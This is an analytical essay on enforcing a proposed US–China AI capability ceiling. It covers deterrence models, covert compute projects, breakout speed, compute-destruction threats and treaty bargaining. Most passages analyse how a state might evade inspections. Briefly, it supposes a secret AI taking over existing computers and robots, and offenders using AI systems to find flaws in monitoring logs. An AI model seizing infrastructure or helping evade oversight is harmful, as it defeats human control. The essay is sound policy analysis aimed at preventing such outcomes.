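Complying forever is worth v/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth (v + g)/(1 − δ(1 − p)), because the cheater reaches each further period only with chance 1 − p. Compliance pays if

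g ≤ vδp/(1 − δ)

Suppose v = 1 and δ = 0.9. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.5, a state does better by complying unless cheating adds more than 4.5 times the agreement's benefit in every period. If p is 0.1, that limit on g falls to 0.9. Impatience also lowers the limit. If δ is 0.5, because a leader expects to lose office or thinks the race is nearly over, the limit at p = 0.5 falls from 4.5 to 0.5.

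In the model, a cheater who is caught loses everything, but a state with a decisive lead could ignore the punishment. If gaining that lead takes k steps, one per period, and the chance of detection in each period is p, the chance of completing them all undetected is (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, this is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six.

The last column of the table shows how valuable a decisive lead would have to be before a state risked cheating for it. The calculation assumes that v = 1 and δ = 0.9, and that cheating brings no extra benefit until the lead is complete.

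| Steps needed | Chance of detection per step | Chance of completing them undetected | Value of the lead at which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 92 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | about 990 |
| 6 | 25% | 17.8% | 76 |
| 6 | 10% | 53% | 22 |

Complying forever is worth 10 on the same scale. With a 50% chance of detection, doubling the number of steps makes the agreement more than ten times as robust by this measure. A government that believed a decisive lead would permanently settle world politics might still value that lead above 990.

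### When smaller violations are harder to detect

Halving the size of the steps helps much less if it also makes violations harder to detect. Suppose three steps become six and the chance of detecting a violation at each step falls from 50 to 25 per cent. As the table shows, a cheater then has a 17.8 per cent chance of success, up from 12.5 per cent with three larger steps. The smaller steps help only if the chance of detection at each step stays above about 29 per cent. Similarly, under the first inequality, if a smaller step halves both g and p, compliance is exactly as hard to sustain as before.

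Under the capability tests discussed earlier, a cheater could be more likely to escape detection by taking many small steps than a few large ones. With a standard error of four index points, inspectors would catch 80 per cent of ten-point violations but only 35 per cent of five-point ones. If a decisive lead took 30 points and each check were independent, a cheater would have a 0.8 per cent chance of completing three ten-point steps undetected and a 7.5 per cent chance of completing six five-point steps undetected.

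One reply is that small violations matter only if they add up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that spies between the world wars could not tell when a warship was slightly over the size limit. The British Admiralty accepted this because it expected to notice a large excess. Inspectors of AI could keep a running total of missing chips and unexplained computing time, which would make a cheater easier to detect with every step. A running total works less well if the first hidden model helps to build the next.

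The checks may also fail together. Suppose a 50 per cent chance of detection means a 50 per cent chance that an intelligence agency has a source inside the secret project. Without a source, the agency may miss all six steps, so the cheater's overall chance of success could be 50 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent. Repeating the same check adds little in that case. The governments would need several methods that fail for different reasons.

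The states can also inspect more often than they raise the ceiling, which keeps inspections frequent while leaving each step large enough to measure. If a monthly check has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the checks are independent, nine checks have a 61 per cent chance of exposing it.

### Punishing small violations

Dubovik and Parakhonyak dispute Schelling's claim that dividing a threat makes it more effective. They assume that governments cannot answer a minor violation with a major punishment, because voters, legislators or allies would think it unreasonable. A series of minor violations, each met with an equally minor response, can then end in full conflict.

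In their example, both players get 0 if they cooperate and −3 if they fight. A player who attacks a cooperative partner gets 2 in that round. Cooperation survives if δ is at least 0.4. They then add an intermediate action, such as a cyberattack, which gives the attacker 1. If the victim may only respond in kind, both get −1 from then on, and cooperation requires δ to be at least 0.5. When δ is between 0.4 and 0.5, players who would have kept the peace if their only choices were peace and war instead escalate into conflict one level at a time.

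Dubovik and Parakhonyak also prove that, however patient the players are, some choice of intermediate actions destroys cooperation if responses can never exceed the violation. But if the payoffs change evenly from one level to the next, adding steps leaves cooperation exactly as stable as before. They also discuss an earlier paper by Friedman and Samuelson, who found that small punishments can sustain cooperation between patient players. Friedman and Samuelson match the punishment to what the cheater gains, whereas Dubovik and Parakhonyak match it to the size of the violation.

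An AI treaty should base the penalty for a violation on what the cheater gains. A model only three points above the ceiling could be the first that can automate most AI research, so allowing the victim to exceed the ceiling by three points would be a weak punishment. A better penalty would remove the advantage, for example by sealing the model and cutting the offender's training compute until the other side had caught up. The governments would have to agree on this in advance, because after a violation the offender would call it disproportionate.

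### The last step and the growing prize

Repetition deters cheating only while both states have valuable future cooperation to lose. Suppose both governments know that the tenth step is the last. Cheating on it would lose them no future cooperation, so each expects the other to cheat. Because they expect cheating at the tenth step whatever happens at the ninth, they have no reason to comply at the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the agreement fails at the first.

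Schelling's donors can make the last payment so small that it hardly matters, but a moving ceiling may end with its most important step, the one to superintelligence. After that step, there may be no chance to punish a state that cheated.

An uncertain end is less damaging. If the agreement has a 10 per cent chance of ending in any period for unrelated reasons, the effective value of δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81. At even odds of detection, the limit on g then falls from 4.5 to about 2.1, which leaves some room for cooperation. The governments could therefore let the evidence on safety determine the final date instead of fixing it in advance. They could also arrange for some benefits, such as shared control of the most advanced systems, to continue after the last step, so that a cheater would still have something to lose.

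*Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games* (2000) shows that a small switching cost can make some commitments credible even when both players know when the game will end. But in a prisoner's dilemma, that cost discourages the victim from switching to punishment as well as the other player from starting to cheat. A treaty would need to make cheating slow and difficult while keeping the response quick and easy. Plan A's arrangements for destroying data centres would keep a punishment available even at the end, if each government believed that the other would use it.

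The temptation to cheat also grows during the agreement. A secret lead of one step means little while models are weak, but near expert level it might greatly speed up the cheater's research. With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the required chance of detection is g/9, so it rises from 11 to 89 per cent if g, the gain from cheating, grows from 1 to 8. The benefits of compliance would probably grow too, so the required chance rises only if the gain from cheating grows faster. Raising a nuclear limit can instead reduce the need for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when both sides openly have many.

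Small steps are also less likely to expose a dishonest partner early if the gain from a single betrayal keeps growing. With δ = 0.9, a cheater does better by waiting if that gain grows by more than about 11 per cent a period. Such a state might comply perfectly for years and cheat only when the gain was large enough. Past compliance is therefore no reason to relax inspections. Before the ceiling rises, inspectors should have to show that they can detect violations at the next level.

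### What inspection gives away

All these calculations treat better detection as an improvement, but inspections also expose the state that admits them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other decides whether to make a deal or respond with sanctions, weapons or war. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

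Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model, however quickly a state could arm and however slowly its rival could respond. A victim that sees cheating as soon as it starts is no worse off than without an agreement. Monitoring does not have to be perfect, because the cheater also loses the benefits of the deal. If that carried over to AI, a fast breakout would not by itself rule out a ceiling, as long as inspectors noticed it immediately and had learned nothing else that their government could exploit.

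Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three sets of negotiations. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it no longer had the weapons they were looking for. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The documents show that governments feared exposure. It is harder to show that they would have signed if inspections had been harmless, because secrecy is also a convenient excuse for rejecting a deal. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own generals had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

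AI is a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Inspections have to be more intrusive when civilian and military activity look alike, and they are more dangerous when other secrets are nearby. Data centres have both problems. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states can't simply ban the whole technology, because they want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

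The most encouraging precedent is a 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled on closer monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the system good enough.

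The network taps and sealed computers proposed for AI data centres follow the same principle. Coe and Vaynman also suggest neutral inspectors and better ways of observing a country from outside. Both sides would have to trust that the inspectors were honest and that none of them were spies. An open society is also easier to watch from outside than a closed one, so the United States might need more access to China than China needed to the United States.

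### Racing against a known rival

The same information could make a race more dangerous if the agreement failed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

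If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams. It sets μ at 1, so that abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
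|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does ignorance of the teams' capabilities, which is a problem for a treaty built on inspection. But the teams in the model can only race. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of agreements to stop racing, and that teams might agree to take more precautions than they would in a race.

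The model contains a good argument for such an agreement. Under all three conditions, the most capable team wins, because the others cut their precautions too. If every team had to take full precautions, the same team would win without a disaster. The leader would lose nothing by accepting such a rule if it could verify that the others were following it. The AI Futures Project makes a related suggestion for AI companies. Once they all trust the same risk assessments, they could reduce their risks a little at a time, each in response to the others. The group warns that this would be very fragile, because one defector could restart the race.

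If a ceiling failed, the two states might face a worse race than the one they had escaped. In the model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means 90 per cent. A ceiling keeps the two states close together, so they would start the new race almost level, and each would know how close the other was. If both governments understand this, they have more reason to keep the agreement. But the same fear could push a government that expects the agreement to fail into breaking it first.

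## Whether one side could still gain a decisive lead

A ceiling keeps two states level only in the AI they declare. Either could still pull ahead by training a more capable model in secret, by openly exceeding the ceiling when the deal fails, or by getting more out of permitted models. The danger in each case depends on how far ahead a state could get before its rival noticed and responded.

### A covert project

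Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that secret state projects were one of the main concerns behind Plan A from the start. The AI Futures Project therefore modelled how many chips and how much power such a project could obtain, and how fast its research would go. Timewell credits Halstead, who co-wrote the plan, with leading this work. It produced the estimate mentioned earlier, which Astral Codex Ten reported, that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

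The project would be slow because it would have little compute. In the scenario's example, China's secret site has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The example is not extreme. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, although a government could hardly gather all of it in one place.

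A rule of thumb shows how much this shortage matters. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson. If the monitored projects have R times as much compute as the secret one, the secret one is slower by a factor of

N = 5^(log₁₀ R)

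With 1.5 per cent of the chips hidden, R is about 66 and N about 19. If the monitored projects could get from the ceiling to superintelligence in one year, the secret project would need about 19 years. In the scenario's example, where R is 200, it would need about 41 years. This calculation is rougher than the group's model, but both give more than a decade.

The rule also suggests that a secret project hidden from the rival for three years would advance about as far as the monitored projects could in two months. Once the rival found out, it could suspend its own limit and catch up in roughly two months. The chips that both states run below the ceiling are therefore a reserve against cheating, though using that reserve means giving up the ceiling.

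### What better algorithms do to the estimate

All this assumes that the secret project gets little help from better algorithms. Suppose that training superintelligence would take three months on all the monitored chips. A state with 1.5 per cent of the total would have to run its hidden chips 66 times as long, or about 16 years. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, it needs only T years, where

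(gᵀ − 1)/ln g = 16.4

The left side is the total work done by the hidden chips, measured in years of work at the initial efficiency. The table gives T for several hidden shares and rates of progress.

| Share of chips hidden | Constant efficiency | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 years | 11 years | 5.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.5% | 16 years | 5 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
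| 5% | 4.8 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

At MIRI's estimate of threefold progress a year, the 16 years shrink to less than three. Even if investigators found enough of the hidden chips to cut the hidden share from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent, they would gain less than two and a half years at that rate.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and three months on every monitored chip is only an illustration. Even if it took ten times as much, the secret project would finish in 4.7 years at threefold annual progress. The calculation favors the project by letting it adopt each new algorithm in the middle of training. If the project had to use one algorithm throughout, and needed only the original three months' worth of compute, it would do best to wait about two years and eight months and then train for 11 months, or roughly three and a half years in all.

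Plan A's research transparency makes this problem worse, since a covert project can use published algorithms too. But most of Plan A's progress comes from additional compute, which a covert project cannot copy. Davidson suggests that legal projects could also favour algorithms that work only at large scale, and design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. If a covert project could use only the remaining tenth, its annual improvement would fall from threefold to about 12 per cent, and it would need more than nine years. The commenter gave no source for the 90 per cent figure, and the estimate of a decade may depend on it.

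Restricting the research to the two governments would not solve the problem either. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each side could run it without the other knowing.

### Arguments about the covert-project estimate

Anyone who thinks a small secret project could quickly build superintelligence should be even more alarmed by an open race. Kokotajlo argues that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, companies with far more compute could do it in a few months at most. By the rule above, a project with 66 times as much compute would need about six weeks.

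This is a reason to prefer a ceiling to a race, but it doesn't show that the ceiling would work. Under Plan A, the monitored projects stop for years at expert level while a cheater continues. The risk depends on how long the pause lasts compared with how long the secret project needs. The scenario makes this problem easier by assuming reliable lie detectors by 2037. Officials can then prove that they aren't cheating, or have to explain why they won't try.

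Chip failures may help enforce the ceiling more than the group claims. A critic commenting on the announcement said that, as they understood it, most AI chips break after about five years of use, and that they did not recall the group's analysis addressing this. If the critic is right, a project that needed more than ten years would have to replace its chips at least twice while both governments were auditing the factories.

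The same critic would rather dismantle the chip industry than let it grow, and thinks a secret AI would be less dangerous without that industry. The AI would have to build its own computers and robots before it could threaten anyone, and other states would notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, it could try to take over part of an enormous existing legal stock of computers and robots. The critic puts the chance that espionage would discover a secret project at more than 70 per cent.

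One of Plan A's authors agreed that dismantling the industry might be at least as good, but worried about a long deadlock. With almost all legal AI research stopped, a project with 100,000 chips could slowly improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or more and end up years ahead of everyone else.

### How stored compute speeds up a breakout

The chips that protect against a covert project also make an open breakout more dangerous. From about 2030, Plan A holds AI software near the point where an intelligence explosion could begin, while the stock of chips keeps growing. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that total compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed later, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take much less time.

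| Year of collapse | Total compute (2030 = 1) | Length of the explosion | Progress in the first day, at the 2030 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 day |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 25 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | The whole year's |

Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which a state that was one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month away in 2033. Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving a treaty, which would then be longer than the state needed to reach superintelligence.

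The 2040 figure is uncertain. The plan's range gives anything from about five hours to a day and a half, depending on how fast compute grows in the later 2030s. More importantly, the rule comes from estimates for a tenfold change in compute, and here it has to cover a 10,000-fold change. Some parts of AI research, such as training steps that must run in sequence, may take time however many chips there are. But even if the explosion in 2040 took a hundred times as long as the table gives, it would last only two months.

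Unused algorithms could accumulate along with chips. Companies may publish algorithms that regulators then consider too dangerous to use, and a state that broke the shared limit could adopt all of them at once. Davidson also notes that more and more companies and countries would have enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion. Each would have a reason to start first, for fear that another might.

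He thinks how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who sees a 99 per cent chance that an ordinary race ends in human extinction loses almost nothing if a failed deal makes the race faster, but someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, could lose a great deal. However, if a deal collapsed in 2035, states would have had five years of safety research, and one that knew more about alignment might handle a faster explosion better than it would have handled a slow one in 2030. It could also choose not to go at full speed, though its rival would have the same choice and the same fears.

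### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's answer is that each state should be able to destroy the computers that the other has added under the deal. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. It would work as follows:

1. Each state builds its new data centres within the other's reach. In the scenario, the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.
2. The new chips work only while they receive coded messages from the rival government.
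3. If one state begins something dangerous, the public research logs reveal it, and the other protests, bargains and threatens ordinary penalties such as tariffs.
4. If the project continues, the rival stops sending the messages, and the chips stop working.
5. If the offender has disabled the controls on its chips, the rival seizes or bombs the data centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips themselves before they fall into enemy hands.
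6. The offender destroys the other side's new data centres in return.
7. Both states are left with about as much compute as they had before the deal, which they have kept in "cold storage", out of each other's reach.

The foreign locations are supposed to prevent a wider war. A Chinese missile strike on data centres outside Washington could easily start one, whereas a strike on a remote site in Mongolia might not. Kokotajlo would choose other host countries if these two refused. He thinks Mongolia, for instance, might accept in return for money, partial ownership and a say in how AI develops.

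Plan A also puts chip factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy, because destroying data centres alone would not be enough once AI systems and robots could quickly build new ones. Davidson points out that carrying out the threat would by then mean destroying most of the physical economy.

### Whether the threat is credible

The earlier calculation of when compliance pays assumed that a state would punish any cheating it detected. Davidson doubts that it would, even if it could act in time. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because the victim would strike back. Under Plan A, the state enforcing the agreement has to strike first and risk retaliation, so the threat of mutual destruction may deter the enforcer instead of the cheat.

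Suppose that destroying the rival's computers would cost a government C, including its own losses. If it does nothing, it faces a loss of L with probability q. It has a reason to act only if

q > C/L

If C is a fifth of L, the government should tolerate a rival's breakout when it puts the chance of disaster below 20 per cent. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, C rises, and so does the risk a rival can impose without being punished. A government that wants to break out should therefore do so gradually, with a plausible safety case.

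Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, and American companies that have made real progress on alignment and start an intelligence explosion. Other governments have doubts, but are "too chicken" to carry out a threat that would destroy their own economies over something that will probably go well. The United States ignores the threat. He still prefers this to the present situation, because several years of slower progress and public argument would have come first, and because the other governments would have acted if they were frightened enough. Carrying out the threat would also do too much economic damage for governments to use it over tariffs or other ordinary disputes.

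That defence is reasonable as long as governments judge the danger well, but it fails if they are wrong about q. Kokotajlo himself considers bad judgement by regulators the plan's greatest weakness.

Delay is another problem. In 2033, three days would be a fifth of the 15-day explosion in the table. Before losing its data centres, the offender could copy its model and new algorithms elsewhere and start the next race with a large advantage. Continuous public logs would make the delay much shorter than monthly inspections, between which a company might go unchecked for weeks. But an offender would gain time if it had corrupted the logs or assigned millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in them. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, and that no state should station forces near its own data centres abroad.

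### Whether it is safe in a crisis

A threat this large could also tempt a government to carry it out just to gain an advantage. Davidson reports that in Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. The compute in cold storage is divided as it was before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China had 8 per cent. Destroying everything else would therefore leave the United States with ten times as much compute as China, up from less than twice as much. By the earlier rule, American AI research would go from about 1.5 times as fast as China's to five times as fast.

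*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the opposite temptation. If the American economy depended more on AI chips than China's did, China could come out ahead by crippling everyone's compute. Both suspicions are plausible, and a government that held either might act first in a crisis over Taiwan.

A government might also hesitate for too long, since it would have no warning as clear as a missile on radar. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but mistakes far more dangerous. If such a system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, it would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of destroying most of the world economy by mistake within a decade.

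Withholding the coded messages would be a better first response. A government could stop its rival's chips this way for a day or two, then restart them if the alarm turned out to be false. The rival would probably stop the government's chips in return, but both would lose a few days' output instead of their data centres, so the threat to withhold messages would be much easier to believe. The governments could also agree in advance that a suspicious log triggers a two-day halt on both sides. These halts would work only if neither side could secretly disable the controls, and the physical threat would remain in case one did.

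### Letting algorithms advance instead

Like the Lightcone contributor mentioned earlier, Davidson would rather restrict compute and let algorithms advance, at least at first. If the deal collapsed, the two states would then race with little more compute than they had at the start. He also argues that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that change their minds can build data centres later, but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth that they already had. (The valuation is illustrative, but stocks on the scale of the 2030s in Plan A could hardly be worth less.)

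Kokotajlo calls the proposal reasonable and says he would be very happy with such a plan, but he sees reasons to prefer more chips. Governments can destroy chips, but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. New designs are also more likely than larger versions of a familiar design to break existing alignment methods. A safe method, such as one that keeps an AI system's reasoning in readable language, might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. A world that builds data centres could supply that much within a year or two.

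Adding chips makes a breakout more dangerous by speeding it up, and better algorithms do the same for a covert project. Davidson leans towards starting with algorithms but is not sure which is safer. His argument about reversibility seems right for the first few years, as long as the governments can keep the new algorithms from spreading. The case for starting with algorithms is much weaker if everyone publishes them.

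### Sabotage without an agreement

States could also try to prevent a decisive lead without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Center for AI Safety describes it as a threat of preventive sabotage against any state that aggressively pursues AI dominance. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to openly striking a data centre with missiles. The three men think such sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

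Mowshowitz calls Plan A's compute destruction a version of MAIM, but the two differ in ways that affect whether a government would act. Under MAIM, a state that secretly sabotages a rival's training run does not automatically lose its own data centres, so it may be more willing to act. The threat also extends to undeclared projects if spies find them. But the targets are on the rival's home territory, and each state has to decide alone when the other has gone too far, so a government could start a conflict by misreading an ordinary training run.

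Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The victim can repair the damage, improve its security and spread its work over more sites, and may try harder once it knows its rival is willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to strengthen their domestic chip industries, which would give each state more compute to defend and to use in a race.

A ceiling would make deterrence safer by defining what counts as going too far and giving both governments evidence about whether anyone has done so. Deterrence could also support a ceiling by giving an outsider or a cheat something to fear. Without inspections, the missing warning signal would be a worse problem than under Plan A, because the experts would be arguing over intelligence reports instead of public logs.

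### Lawful advantages below the ceiling

If two states have equally capable models, the one that can run many more copies is stronger. With the 2040 shares in Plan A, the United States could run 1.75 times as many expert-level AI workers as China, down from a tenfold advantage before the deal. As Kokotajlo says, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep one in compute, though it would lose most of its compute lead too.

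Davidson worries that China might win a race after a collapse. If neither side destroyed the other's computers, China would have nearly caught up in chips and algorithms. If each side destroyed the other's, China would lose ground in compute but keep the new algorithms and probably much better chip technology. He thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance, but he would like a version that preserved more of the present balance.

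The state that deploys AI faster can also gain an advantage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), which compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in each part of the AI industry, rates the G7 group as dominant in digital applications and services and China as dominant in connected devices. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists other Chinese strengths, including batteries, electricity, drones and industrial robots, alongside American leads in rockets and passenger jets. If a ceiling gave both states equally good AI engineers, the state with more factories and power stations might benefit more. On present evidence, this would favour China.

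Armed forces could also use every permitted model. New aircraft or drones need production lines, which satellites and inspectors can see, so the other side would usually have months or years to respond. Cyber weapons need no factory and give much less warning. A ceiling that also limited specific abilities could keep the most dangerous cyber models out of general use. Against everything else, a state's main protection would be equally capable AI for its own defence.

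Unequal economic growth works more slowly but could matter more in the end. In Alexander's example, the ratio between the two economies doubles about every three years. The slower-growing state would have plenty of time to notice the trend in public statistics, but it would have trouble finding a response short of war.

Plan A therefore restricts AI-run industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor, and caps growth in robot and compute production at fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Equal limits on growth freeze whatever ratio exists when they begin, so each government would want them to begin while it was ahead. They also don't help a state that cannot grow as fast as the limit allows. A limit on the ratio would be safer, but the faster-growing country would have to hold back its economy for its rival's sake.

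### States outside the deal

Other countries currently have too little compute to win a race, but far more than a covert project could hide. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 the United States has a little under 70 per cent of the world's compute, China around 15, Europe around 5 and everyone else around 11. By the earlier rule, Europe would need almost eight years to make the progress that the rest of the world together could make in one. In an alternative future where Europe triples its share to 15 per cent, it would need less than three and a half years.

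The United States and China could slow an outsider for at least a few years by refusing it new chips, because they would jointly control the supply. But an excluded country would have a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and countries already in the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could refuse to cooperate. Rodriguez and Cox therefore say the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Kokotajlo expects this expansion to take a year or two.

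Alexander treats countries other than the United States and China as a minor matter, on the grounds that none of them can do much with AI. That may be true in 2029, but not later in the scenario. Those countries hold 45 per cent of the world's compute by 2040, and Plan A itself involves spreading the chips and publishing the algorithms.

Destroying a violator's compute is more complicated when the agreement has more members. Suppose Europe puts half of its data centres where the United States can destroy them and half where China can. The United States then has to trust China to destroy the second half. If China and Europe broke the limit together, the United States could not stop them. Every major power could have an off switch for every new chip, but then any one of them could shut down the others' chips, even over a trade dispute. Requiring two powers to agree to a shutdown would prevent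 this, but it would also protect an offender whose ally refused to agree.

### When a ceiling prevents a lead and when it only delays one

The ceiling works against a covert project if the legal projects finish their safety research before the hidden chips can produce superintelligence. With 1.5 per cent of chips hidden and the same three-month benchmark, a ten-year pause is safe only if the efficiency available to the secret project improves by no more than about 10 per cent a year. For a five-year pause, the limit is about 50 per cent a year. If efficiency triples each year, the secret project could produce superintelligence in less than three years, and inspectors would have to find it before then.

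A breakout leaves less room for error. Suppose the governments need a week to recognise it and respond, and want the offender to complete no more than a tenth of an explosion in that week. A full explosion must then take at least 70 days. If it would have taken a year at the start of the deal, compute can grow only about tenfold before an explosion would take less than 70 days. At the rate Plan A projects for the early 2030s, tenfold growth takes less than a year and a half. After that, the governments need either a response that works within hours, such as halting the chips remotely, or a limit on the number of chips.

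A tenfold limit would leave the reserve against cheating intact. The monitored projects would have 66 times as much compute as the hidden one on the first day, enough to match three years of secret work in about two months. Multiplying their compute by another thousand would shorten this to less than a day, but that gain hardly seems worth the much faster race that would follow if the deal collapsed.

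An advantage gained within the treaty's rules grows slowly enough for governments to catch it in yearly reviews, provided the treaty lets them adjust each side's share of chips and robots as well as the capability ceiling. If the treaty covers only AI models, the state with the stronger economy can follow every rule and still gain a decisive lead, though it would take years instead of weeks.

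## Whether the United States and China would agree

The United States leads in AI, so the same ceiling for both countries holds back American companies more than Chinese ones. Chinese companies can catch up while American companies wait below the limit. If the governments instead design the limit to preserve the American lead, China has to accept second place and admit inspectors who help keep it there. Each government will sign only if it expects to do better under the agreement than in a race.

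### What each side gives up

Plan A argues that an enforced shared limit on AI capability would suit both countries. China would draw level with a rival it might otherwise never catch. The United States would lose its lead in algorithms but would still have more chips, and it would no longer have to take risks with safety to stay ahead. How attractive each government finds this depends on how dangerous it believes a race would be.

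A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the winner of a race gets all the influence that advanced AI brings, while a catastrophe leaves both states with nothing. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the leader wins with probability p. Under an agreement, the chance of catastrophe is c and the leader gets a share x of the influence. Both states prefer the agreement if

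(1 − d)p/(1 − c) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − d)(1 − p)/(1 − c)

In the table, p is 80 per cent. The first row uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 per cent risk at full speed and Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk under Plan A. The other rows use a lower risk for a race.

| Risk in a race | Risk under an agreement | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest share the follower would leave it | Would both accept a tie? |
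|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 24% | 94% | Yes |
| 40% | 15% | 56% | 86% | No |
| 10% | 5% | 76% | 81% | No |

In every row, both states would prefer some agreement to a race, but the leader would accept half of the influence only in the first. If the risk under the agreement is 15 per cent, the leader would accept half only when it puts the risk of a race at about 47 per cent or more. A president who shared the authors' fears might sign Plan A, while one who put the risk of a race at 10 per cent would demand about three-quarters of the influence.

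The two governments must also roughly agree on who would win. Suppose China, in the last row, thinks it has an even chance instead of one in five. China would then leave the United States at most 53 per cent, but the United States would still demand 76. No agreement would be possible, even though both would be safer with one.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the United States and China will reach the agreement it depends on. Even if both countries fear AI, they must still agree on who keeps the lead, who sees the best research and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A attracts China by offering it algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.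 Inspectors can check whether a state is keeping its promises, but the state still needs a reason to keep them as technology and leaders change.

Friedman also objects to the authors' expectation that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once it understands the stakes, which would move it from the bottom row of the calculation to the top. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI from an international consortium that exposes their research and limits the Party's power.

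Agreement would be at least as complicated on the American side, where private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear property claims. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes that the United States could command industry as China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as the United States is. Friedman also cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

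Friedman is right that the scenario skips the bargaining, and Scott Alexander acknowledges that it assumes good American decisions. But terms acceptable to both states could still exist. If an agreement makes both states safer and they agree on their chances in a race, some division of the benefits suits both. The hard part is finding a practical way to divide the benefits unequally.

### Terms between a tie and second place

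The most direct method is a fixed ratio, such as the one for battleships in the 1922 Washington treaty. The United States might get a higher limit on training compute, or a ceiling several index points above China's. Japan resented its smaller share under the treaty, and China might resent a lower limit too. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) assumes that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

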